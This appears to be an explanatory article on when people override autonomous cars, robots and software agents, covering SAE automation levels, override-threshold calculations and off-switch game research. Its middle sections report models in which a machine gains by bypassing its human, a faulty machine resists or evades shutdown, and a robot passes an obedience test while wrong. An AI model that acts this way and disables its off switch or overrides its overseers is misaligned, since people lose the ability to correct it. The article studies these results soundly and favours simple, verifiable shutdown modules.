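# Human override of autonomous systems whose behaviour looks morally unclear

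## What the observer sees and why it can lead to an override

Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and software agents that carry out tasks on someone's computer, choose their own actions for a stretch of time. Most operate near people who can stop them. An override happens when someone with the authority and the means takes control from a system or halts it. Designers build in that power because systems fail. But people step in based on what they can see, which is usually a small part of what the system has sensed and planned, so they sometimes stop a system that was about to behave well.

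In an invented example, a partly automated car travels at 50 km/h towards a crossing where cars must give way, and a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The car has detected her and will stop in time. It brakes firmly and rather late, at 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 28 metres to stop. When the driver is in control, he brakes more gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and would have started 48 metres before the crossing. For the 20 metres in between, roughly a second and a half, the car holds its speed exactly as it would if it had missed her. The driver can't tell whether it has detected her, so he grabs the wheel and swerves into a lane he hasn't checked.

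In *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions*, Benn and Grastien (2021) named this problem and argued that a robot should, roughly, avoid even permissible behaviour that could appear impermissible. Evidence on the problem comes from formal models, planning algorithms, experiments, surveys, road records and reports on software agents.

### What the driver is missing

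The driver is an observer, meaning someone who sees some of a system's behaviour and could step in. His observation is partial because he can see the car's speed and heading but not what it has detected or plans to do. Behaviour is morally ambiguous when what the observer has seen fits both a permissible course of action and an impermissible one. For example, a steady 50 km/h fits both braking at 28 metres and never braking.

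A permissible plan is a sequence of actions that breaks none of the moral or legal constraints in force. *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* (Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux, 2021) introduces the stricter idea of an acceptable plan, which is a permissible plan that an observer who saw only part of it would also infer to be permissible. The car's plan in the example is permissible but not acceptable. If the car had begun to slow at 48 metres, the stop would have been acceptable too, at least to this driver.

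Early braking would also have been legible, meaning that an observer could quickly and correctly infer the car's goal or its respect for a rule. The driver needs to make that inference before the crossing, but some observers can wait longer. In the worked example of Grastien and colleagues, the observer receives the record of a delivery truck's trip only after the truck has returned, so a plan can be acceptable without becoming clear at any particular moment.

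Software that checks other software has a similar difficulty. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes a program that receives only part of the sequence of actions a set of agents perform, has to detect whether any of them broke a norm, and applies a sanction when it detects a violation. Unlike that program, which judges past actions, the driver has to judge something that hasn't happened yet, and he can't wait for the missing observations because a collision might happen first.

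### Who can step in

The field of driving automation has the most developed vocabulary for who is supposed to do what. *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typical human driver could).

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the feature and responds when it does something inappropriate. SAE says this supervision is needed because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. In its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE tells these drivers that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". Under SAE's table of roles, reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver takes over "whenever required or desired" and the system disengages immediately on request.

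The car in the example is Level 2, so its driver was doing his job, which is to watch for the failure he thought he saw. That duty seems bound to produce some unneeded takeovers. To avoid them all, a supervisor would have to wait until failure was certain, which is too late at a crossing.

At SAE Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise the car but must respond when it issues a request to intervene. Taking control without such a request is an unprompted takeover, and SAE expects the car to give up control when this happens. The swerve at the crossing was also unprompted.

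At Level 4 the same person is a passenger. The car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, and its maker may leave out the driving controls, perhaps providing an emergency stop lever instead. Where controls exist, the car may delay handing over control if doing so immediately would be hazardous. SAE gives the examples of a car in a tight curve, which hands over control gradually as the person's steering shows that he is ready, and a car in a high-speed convoy, which leaves the convoy first. A Level 4 car at the crossing might keep control for that second and a half and then stop. If it had failed to detect the pedestrian, the same delay would have prevented the passenger from intervening, which was her last safeguard.

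These roles depend on how the feature was designed, not on what people do. SAE International notes that a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. Likewise, a car designed for Level 4 remains a Level 4 car while a test driver supervises it on public roads. Test drivers matter because their takeovers are recorded. A disengagement is the recorded end of automated driving in a test vehicle, whether the human or the system ends it.

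Remote staff mostly do not supervise the vehicles they assist. The robotaxi company Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. About 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Only the company's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told Senator Edward Markey, whose office collected answers from seven companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

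An operator who only answers an autonomous system's questions has little opportunity to override it by mistake, but can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

(The official vocabulary is a mess on this point. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts it as remote driving merely to monitor the road from beyond line of sight, ready for immediate and safety-critical intervention. The EU regulation that DGITM (2024), a French transport directorate, quotes has a "remote intervention operator" who may not drive the vehicle. In its ordinary sense, intervention covers any way of stepping in.)

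A passer-by has no controls for a driverless car, but she can interfere with it by standing in its way. Interference means obstructing or disturbing a system without being in charge of it. A police officer falls somewhere between a passer-by and a driver. If he announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign, SAE does not treat him as their driver, because he only creates conditions that the cars must sense. He overrides a car if it correctly interprets his signal to stop and does so. Otherwise, he can only interfere with it as a passer-by would.

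The user of a software agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on the user's behalf, can usually refuse a step or shut the agent down. But the user sees a stream of commands and messages, and may not know what the agent read three steps earlier that makes the present step sensible. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) considers morally sensitive work such as firefighting, where agents can often perform tasks with minimal human control and may themselves decide who makes the moral decisions. This resembles a Level 3 automated car's request to intervene, because the human steps in when the machine calls for it, which does not help with problems the machine fails to notice.

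### Hidden facts and contested norms

A system's conduct can look morally unclear for two reasons. Sometimes the observer doesn't know what the system has detected or what it will do next, and would have no complaint if he did. At other times the facts are clear, but people disagree about what is right.

In the crossing example, the problem is mostly that the driver lacks facts the car has. If he knew that the car had detected the pedestrian and would brake at 28 metres, he would have no reason to swerve. The system can also lack facts, so the example should not be read as a reason to trust the car. In one of SAE's illustrations, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag.

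A robot's speech, like its motion, can mislead observers about what it would refuse to do. Jackson and Williams (2022) describe robots that ask for clarification as soon as a command is ambiguous, before any moral reasoning. To take an invented example, if someone orders such a robot to smash the window and it asks, "Which window?", a listener could reasonably conclude that it is willing to smash one, even if it would have refused once it knew which. Jackson and Williams propose that the robot first reason morally about each possible meaning of the command, then answer accordingly.

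In another version of the crossing example, the pedestrian stands a metre back from the kerb, looking at her phone. A display shows that the car has detected her, predicts that she will stay put and is going to drive on slowly. The driver knows everything relevant and still thinks that a car should stop for anyone standing at a crossing. The engineer who set the rule thinks that stopping for everyone near a kerb would make traffic worse and protect nobody, and no fact about the car will settle their disagreement.

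Legible behaviour directly addresses facts hidden from the observer, but it does little to resolve disagreement over norms. Where norms are contested, it could even increase overrides, because a driver who sees clearly what the car is about to do learns sooner that he objects. Such an override would reflect a real disagreement rather than a failure of legibility, and whether the driver should get his way is a separate question.

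Explanations differ from justifications in the same way. An explanation gives the cause of an act. The car kept its speed, for example, because its software had calculated a stopping distance of 28 metres. A justification gives the reason the act was right, which here is that stopping from 28 metres keeps the woman with the phone safe and satisfies the law. The explanation is probably enough for the driver who feared that the car had not detected her. The driver who thinks the car should have stopped for her already has the explanation and needs a justification, which he may reject.

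Real cases mix the two. A driver who knows the car will stop might still think it is wrong to brake so late because it frightens people. The definition of moral ambiguity also assumes that the observer and the system's designers draw the line between permissible and impermissible in the same place. If they don't, a plan can be unambiguous to everyone and still look wrong to some of them.

### Four outcomes

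Whether an intervention was needed depends on what the system would otherwise have done. That gives four outcomes.

| | The observer steps in | The observer leaves the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The system was about to do wrong** | A needed intervention: the car has missed the pedestrian and the driver brakes | A missed intervention: the car has missed her and the driver trusts it |
| **The system was about to act permissibly** | An unneeded intervention: the car would have stopped and the driver swerves | Rightly leaving it alone: the driver waits and the car stops |

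Missed interventions can kill people. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, an older literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, recounts the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was running on Autopilot when a tractor trailer crossed the highway. Its emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver did not try to avoid the trailer. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. Anything that makes drivers slower to step in, including a reassuring display, has to be weighed against cases like this one.

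An intervention is counterproductive if its outcome is worse than if the observer had left the system alone. An unneeded intervention can be harmless, as when the driver touches the brake a second early on an empty road. A needed intervention can be counterproductive if the observer botches it, as when the car really has failed to detect the pedestrian and the driver swerves away from her into a group of cyclists. An unneeded intervention can also be reasonable. The driver at the crossing may have had good grounds for stepping in, given what he could see. The formal models cover the rule for when he should.

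The driver may also never find out that he was wrong to intervene. A missed intervention leads to a wreck and an investigation, but an unneeded swerve may leave everyone unhurt, and the evidence of what the car would have done can be found only in its logs. The driver believes that he saved the pedestrian, so he'll probably be quicker to grab the wheel next time.

An override can also cause ordinary problems that fall between a harmless tap on the brake and a collision. A passenger who stops a driverless car for no reason strands it in traffic. A user who halts a software agent while it is moving a set of files may leave half of them in each place. Grastien and colleagues list lack of trust, inefficiency, and dangerous and unnecessary interference among the consequences of moral ambiguity.

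The danger comes partly from the manoeuvre (swerving into an unchecked lane is worse than braking early) and partly from the change of control itself. A sudden transfer can startle drivers or confuse them about which mode the car is in, and Banks and colleagues cite research in which most errors occurred in the seconds immediately after a takeover. In partly automated cars, drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after control returns to them. Much of the research that Banks and colleagues review concerns handovers triggered by a failure or a warning, so a driver who was already watching the road and chose when to take over may well do better.

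## Models of when an override helps and when it harms

The driver at the crossing has to choose before he knows whether the car has detected the pedestrian. A short calculation tells him how sure he needs to be. Let p be the probability, given what he has seen, that the car is about to do wrong. Let H be the harm an override prevents if the car is about to do wrong, and C the harm it causes if the car isn't. On average, overriding prevents pH of harm and causes (1 − p)C. It is worth doing when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

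p > C/(C + H).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. Suppose H is 100 and C is 10, in whatever unit measures harm. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The threshold is then 10/110, or 0.091, so the driver should take over if he sees more than one chance in eleven that the car will fail to stop. The threshold is this low because hitting a pedestrian is ten times as bad here as a needless swerve, so he should be willing to make up to ten needless swerves to prevent one collision.

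H and C depend on who intervenes and how. If the driver's overrides fail half the time, H drops to 50 and the threshold rises to 0.167. If he brakes gently instead of swerving, C might be 1, which would lower the threshold to below 0.01.

Doctors make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease, because a doctor can also order a test. She withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. A driver can also test, by glancing at the car's display or by covering the brake and waiting another half second, but a test is only useful if the result arrives while he can still act on it.

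*Flip-Team* (2026) models a human and an autonomous controller that can take over from each other, and adds the possibility that an attempted override fails. An attempt can be optimal only if its chance of success is above a threshold set by the two sides' takeover costs. In the paper's numerical example, override became worthwhile at a success probability of about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was optimal in 32 of 40 time steps. An unreliable override may therefore not be worth attempting even when the human has good reason to worry.

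### What a sign of compliance changes

Suppose the car does wrong in 2% of its approaches to a crossing. That is below the threshold of 0.091, so a driver who knew nothing else should leave the car alone. Now suppose he sees something suspicious, such as the car slowing later than he would, and that this happens in 90% of the wrong approaches and 10% of the permissible ones. Out of 1,000 approaches, 18 of the 20 wrong ones look suspicious, and so do 98 of the 980 permissible ones. The probability that a suspicious-looking approach is wrong is therefore 18/116, or about 0.155.

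So the driver should override, and about 85% of his overrides will be mistaken even though he is being careful. Permissible runs are so much more common than wrong ones that even a fairly good warning sign appears mostly in permissible runs.

Suppose the car now gives a sign of compliance, such as slowing slightly as soon as it detects someone. Planning algorithms can search for behaviour that gives such signs. The sign appears in 95% of permissible runs and 5% of wrong ones, and the driver overrides when it is absent. Mistaken overrides fall from 9.8% of all runs to 4.9%, and the share of wrong runs he catches rises from 90% to 95%. Most of his overrides, 49 out of 68, are still mistaken.

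He could also use both cues. If they are independent of each other among wrong runs and among permissible ones, p reaches the 0.05 threshold for overriding only when the run looks suspicious and the sign is also missing.

| Driver's policy, per 1,000 runs | Mistaken overrides | Wrong runs caught, out of 20 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Override when the run looks suspicious | 98 | 18 | 1,180 |
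| Override when the sign is absent | 49 | 19 | 590 |
| Override only when both hold | 4.9 | 17.1 | 339 |

The last row has the least total harm because there are almost no mistaken overrides, but the driver catches 85.5% of wrong runs, fewer than he did before the car gave any sign. Legible behaviour can therefore make people safer on average while letting slightly more real failures through. Whoever designs the sign has to decide whether that trade is acceptable, though the people in the extra collisions might disagree with the decision.

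These results also depend on the sign being rare in wrong runs. It can appear in one if, for example, a car detects the pedestrian, begins to slow and then loses track of her. If the sign appears in more than about 35% of wrong runs, a driver who relies on it alone does worse than one who relies on the suspicious sight alone.

People don't compute p, though some models of them come close to the rule. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human interventions, assumes that a person steps in based on what she expects the robot to do and how bad the result could be, as when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives evidence that the timing is more complicated. In its data on human interventions, the robot's next action was about as good, relative to the best available one, when people stepped in as when they didn't. But when people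 stepped in, progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. An observer's suspicion seems to build over several steps, whereas the observer in the worked example gets a single glimpse.

### The off-switch game

The threshold rule assumes that the driver can stop the car. A more capable machine might be able to prevent him, and it could have a reason to, since it can't finish its task if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would better achieve its own objective by leaving its off switch working.

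The game has one human and one machine, and the machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or announce the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. The machine's objective is to produce as much value for the human as possible. The human knows how much the act is worth to her, but the machine is unsure.

Suppose a machine is considering an act that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to its human overseer and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the average value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for an overseer who never makes mistakes, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 6. Waiting adds 4 because she knows whether the act is good and the machine does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a rational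 human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability both to the act being good and to it being bad. A machine that aims to maximize value to the human therefore has a reason to wait, even if it isn't specifically programmed to respect the off switch.

Human error makes waiting less valuable. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Acting still yields 2, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.4.

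The 0.4 matches the probability that the act is bad because the stakes are equal on both sides. In that case, a machine that favours acting should wait for the human if and only if her error rate is below its own estimated chance of being wrong. A machine that is 98% sure it is right would wait only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a machine whose estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. Then

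Δ = σ² × (human responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

Human responsiveness is how quickly, on average, a person becomes more likely to allow an act as its value rises. A correction is a decision by her that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having someone whose choices track what she wants. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, operated the switch instead of a person. Waiting for her decision helps when the machine is very uncertain or she is very responsive.

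Their example of the opposite case is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler would probably misuse an off switch, so offering one would be irresponsible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that as a designer raises a machine's uncertainty above what the evidence supports, the machine has more incentive to wait but produces less value. Its value falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

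*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular form of human error, which were assumed for convenience. It shows that, for any pattern of belief and irrationality, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the machine learn the human's preferences from her past choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. With an error-prone human, a machine with no uncertainty never deferred. In 1,000 simulations, a learning method that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences also never deferred, while methods that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

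Waiting for the human can also lower the payoff. If it does so by 1 in the worked case, deferring helps only if she errs less than 30% of the time, instead of 40%. Benavoli and colleagues found that once communication lowers the payoff, a machine certain of the human's preferences never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational, because nothing she could tell it would make up for the loss.

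The biggest assumption is that the machine already tries to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to such a machine, and building one is an open problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the result also assumes the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, learn it, and then decide.

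### Orders from a fallible human

An off switch gives the human one decision, but she usually gives many instructions, and the machine can learn from them what she wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the average extra value it produces compared with following every order.

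A robot that always obeys a person has an advantage of zero by definition, because it follows even her mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers her preferences correctly from her orders, and acts on its average estimate of them, does at least as well on every round. It does strictly better overall unless she is perfectly rational. The worse her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of her preferences.

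The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people can care about, which weakens it as an argument for restricting overrides. In simulations where each action had ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some relevant features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, it became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

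A car might have a model of its owner's preferences that covers speed and comfort, but not whether pedestrians feel frightened. If she keeps ordering it to brake earlier so that it doesn't frighten them, the car treats her orders as noise, because no mix of speed and comfort makes them sensible. More orders of the same kind won't help, because the model leaves out what she cares about.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's list of features is incomplete. A robot with a complete list should nearly always agree with an order when that order is the only evidence it has. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one, considered alone. If it would have disagreed too often, it keeps obeying indefinitely. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and no worse when the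 list was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the games so far, the human knows everything that matters about the act. The driver at the crossing does not know everything that matters, and the car may not have detected something he has noticed, such as the pedestrian's dog running loose across the road.

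Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information while keeping the shared goal and the rational human. In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

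| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Running the code would be worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average value over all four cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code gains 3 on one version and loses only 1 on the other. When the assistant does ask, the human infers that the code is modern, so she refuses on 1.0, where it would crash her computer, and agrees on 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4. In this case, a machine that shares the human's goal does strictly better by bypassing her even though she is perfectly rational, which could never happen in the original game.

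The machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information doesn't always lead the machine to defer more. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant asks about both types of code when she sees only the first digit, but about only one type when she sees the whole number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because she can use her veto more precisely, but only if the assistant's question tells her which type of code it is.

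Letting the human and the machine communicate has similarly odd effects. Adding messages they can send never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, but Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the machine one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A car's display could therefore work well and still lead the car to ask for the driver's approval less often, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of the display.

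In the File Deletion example, the human has the difficult task of working out what it means that the program asked her. Garber and colleagues also analyse a human who infers nothing from the machine's choice to defer, which may describe more real users. Giving this human better information can make the outcome worse, and the machine may then gain by telling her less, even though it is supposed to be on her side.

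It is unclear how often such cases arise in practice, as Garber and colleagues themselves note. Their game also lasts only one round, and asking carries no penalty. They add that the payoffs may leave out part of what the person wants, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the best one for her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adds a small set of separate reward terms to the same game to guarantee that the machine accepts correction. The machine then no longer needs to expect useful information from the person to have a reason to leave the switch working.

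### Do frequent mistakes justify harder overrides?

Whether overriding does net harm depends on H and C as well as on the share of overrides that are mistaken. In the worked example, the driver who overrides at every suspicious sight is wrong 98 times out of 116, or about 85% of the time, but still cuts total harm from 2,000 to 1,180. An engineer who saw only the 85% figure would be tempted to make overriding harder, perhaps with a confirmation prompt or a stiffer steering wheel, which would be a bad idea in this case.

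*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a model in which the override threshold depends on the costs of switching control. It suggests that a person whose tendency to override stays above an upper limit may be intervening too much, and that this is an opportunity to build trust in the automation. However, the driver in the example is following the correct rule when he takes over in 11.6% of runs, so that rate alone doesn't show that he needs reassurance.

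The engineer would be right in some cases. If the car does wrong in only 1% of runs, overriding at the suspicious sight catches nine wrong runs per thousand, preventing 900 units of harm, but it also disturbs 99 permissible runs, causing 990. The break-even rate is about 1.1%. Below it, the driver should ignore the suspicious sight, and if he won't, making the override harder could help.

But the engineer has to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 2%, and failures this rare are hard to count. Suppose she thinks 1% is most likely but allows one chance in ten that an undiscovered fault has pushed the rate to 10%. Her average estimate is then 1.9%, so she should leave the override alone, even though it would be most valuable if the rate were 10%.

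Her count of mistaken overrides is also suspect because it relies on the car's own logs. If the car misclassified the pedestrian as a signpost, its logs will show a clear road and no reason for the override, so a correct override will be counted as a mistake. The more often the human correctly overrides this kind of error, the more mistakes the count will attribute to him.

The same problem can affect a machine's values. In the off-switch game, the machine compares the human's error rate with its own chance of being wrong. If its estimate of what she wants is badly off, it will count her justified interventions as errors, conclude that she is unreliable, and judge it better to bypass her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists an irrational human and an overconfident machine as separate conditions that weaken the result, but in practice an overconfident machine could easily mistake its own overconfidence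 for her irrationality.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through such a failure in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a sign error into the machine's reward function, so it scores the disastrous outcome as +54. A faulty machine takes the risky action even when the human tells it to shut down. This leads to the disastrous outcome in 5% of all cases and contributes −2.5 to the average, more than the remaining cases can make up. The machine is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but not about the reward function that contains the error.

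Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order fixes this version. The human orders the safe action, shuts the machine down if it disobeys, and gets 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the states in which the shutdown order works, it will, and the losses return. Carey also shows how a robot could pass the obedience test that Milli and colleagues propose while being dangerously wrong. If the robot's model merges a good action and a bad one into a single action, the robot will appear to predict every order perfectly but will then carry out the bad action.

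He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for someone to verify, that can overrule the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. This seems right for stopping a machine, and it answers much of the case for harder overrides. A machine shouldn't judge whether the person stopping it is competent if the same fault could corrupt both its conduct and that judgement.

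The strongest argument on the engineer's side is that machines improve and people mostly don't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with a machine's but double-counts whatever they share. A driver might do this if she saw a shadow by the kerb and then took the car's hazard warning, triggered by the same shadow, as independent confirmation. Once the machine is capable enough, it does better alone than combined with such a person. If she combined the information correctly, she would always add something. The model therefore gives some support both to restricting overrides once machines reach that level and to interfaces that show people which information is new. Such interfaces don't require anyone to decide in advance that the machine is the better judge.

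Making overrides less harmful is usually better than making them rarer. In the worked example, if engineers halve the harm of a mistaken override, for instance by having the car check the next lane before it accepts a sharp swerve, total harm falls from 1,180 to 690. If they instead add a confirmation step that blocks half of all overrides, both needed and mistaken, total harm rises to 1,590.

Some restrictions on override are still justified. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirement that a machine shut down on request depend on the circumstances, since different responses may be desirable in different ones. Two examples are a toddler alone in a car and driving in a high-speed convoy. In both, people can define the exception beforehand using facts that don't depend on the car's assessment of its own driving, such as the passenger's age or the gap to the next vehicle.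 A rule that let the car refuse whenever it calculated that the driver was probably mistaken would not meet this condition, because it would rely on the car's own judgement.

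## Should a machine avoid permissible acts that look wrong?

A designer can have the machine act in ways that give an observer less reason to step in, instead of restricting her ability to override it. Benn and Grastien propose a constraint with this aim, which roughly rules out even permissible behaviour if it could appear impermissible. Under this constraint, the car at the crossing would start braking at 48 metres instead of 28.

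The argument starts with an observer who has only partial information and so is unsure whether the robot will do wrong. Grastien and colleagues attribute lost trust, inefficiency and dangerous interference to this doubt. These harms can arise even if the robot never does anything wrong, so anyone who cares about the consequences of its conduct should count them. If two permissible acts are otherwise equal, the one that settles the observer's doubt is better. The constraint goes further by requiring the robot to choose the clearer act, and most of the objections are to this requirement.

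To settle the doubt, the robot has to convey that it understands the norm and is committed to keeping it. Benn and Grastien argue that it sometimes has to show this through its behaviour. One reason is that a robot can easily say one thing and do another. A screen reading "pedestrian detected" shows the driver what the cameras picked up, but he is also worried about whether the car will brake. Slowing down is better evidence because it is the start of what he is waiting for the car to do.

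A robot's morally ambiguous words can also do harm, even if nobody intervenes. The robot that asks which window to smash misrepresents what it would do, and Jackson and Williams add that such questions can weaken people's perception or application of moral norms in the situation. A bystander might become slightly less sure that smashing windows is unacceptable.

Taken literally, the constraint would forbid almost everything. A car driving down any street could, for all an onlooker knows, be about to mount the pavement. Benn and Grastien modify the constraint to take account of preferences and probabilities, and tune it for attitudes to risk. Applied to the crossing, such adjustments might work as follows:

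- With preferences, the driver can disregard wrongs that the car has no reason to commit. It gains nothing by mounting the pavement.
- With probabilities, the car has to avoid only conduct that makes wrongdoing likely enough. In the earlier numbers, a suspicious-looking approach had a 0.155 chance of being wrong and an average approach 0.02. With an override threshold of 0.091, the constraint forbids the suspicious-looking approach and allows the average one.
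- With attitudes to risk, the threshold itself moves. A driver who counts a collision as 1,000 units of harm instead of 100 has a threshold just under 0.01, so even an average approach is too risky for her.

Somebody has to decide whose attitude to risk the car should use, and the choice makes a large difference to how it drives.

### Older arguments about appearing good

Julius Caesar divorced his wife Pompeia after a man slipped into a women-only religious rite at their house, apparently to see her. Called as a witness, Caesar said he knew nothing against the man, but that his wife ought to be above suspicion. *Caesar's Wife* (1992), an article by the philosopher Julia Driver, discusses the moral significance of appearing good. *Judging by Appearances* (Hellman, 2001) extends the subject to professional ethics and government. A judge whose brother is a party to a case should withdraw even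 if she is certain to be fair, because the losing side, in much the same position as the driver of an autonomous car, can't inspect the reasoning behind the decision.

Plato's *Republic* contains the best-known argument for ignoring appearances. Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good even for a perfectly just man who appears unjust in every way. McCarthy (1996), in *Keeping up appearances*, says that Socrates hints the request is somewhat contrived but honours it anyway. Glaucon is asking whether justice benefits the just person, whereas the constraint on robots rests on how appearances affect other people. Someone could therefore agree that justice is good even for a just man who appears unjust, and still want the car to brake early. But if other people's reactions are the only reason for the constraint, it no longer applies when nobody is watching, or when those watching can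 do no harm.

Manners suggest another reason to avoid permissible acts that look wrong. Buss observes in *Appearing Respectful* that moral philosophers and experts on manners give strikingly similar advice, which is to treat people with respect. A car that drives straight at a pedestrian and stops at the last moment leaves her unhurt but frightened, and she has grounds for complaint whether or not anyone overrides the car.

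### What trivial rules tell observers

People often use someone's behaviour in minor matters to predict his behaviour in important ones. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, model a related effect in human groups. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. Silly rules may still mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

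The group in the model relies on its own members to punish violations. In each round, two members meet, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to follow a randomly chosen rule. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and give up a small part of their payoff to signal this in advance. Others never punish. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when he complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If it is silly, his choice doesn't affect her payoff. Ignoring the loss from signalling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know this share, so they have to learn it by watching, and they can leave permanently at any time.

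Silly rules give a group member more chances to see whether bystanders punish violations. They add rounds without displacing the ones that involve important rules, so if nine rules in ten are silly, she sees ten bystanders in the time she would otherwise see one, and risks a loss with only one of them. Suppose that 60% of members punish, but a shock has left her so unsure that her belief has the weight of only two observations, 1.2 for punishers and 0.8 for non-punishers. If she then meets one non-punisher, her estimate of the share who punish falls from 0.6 to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and she has reason to leave a group that is worth staying in. If she instead sees ten bystanders and six of them punish, her estimate is 7.2/12, which is still 0.6.

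Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members with beliefs as weak as these. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of members punished, so that belonging left members worse off, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Silly rules did only harm when members were already confident about the share who punished, because the rules burdened them without giving them useful information. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by reinforcement.

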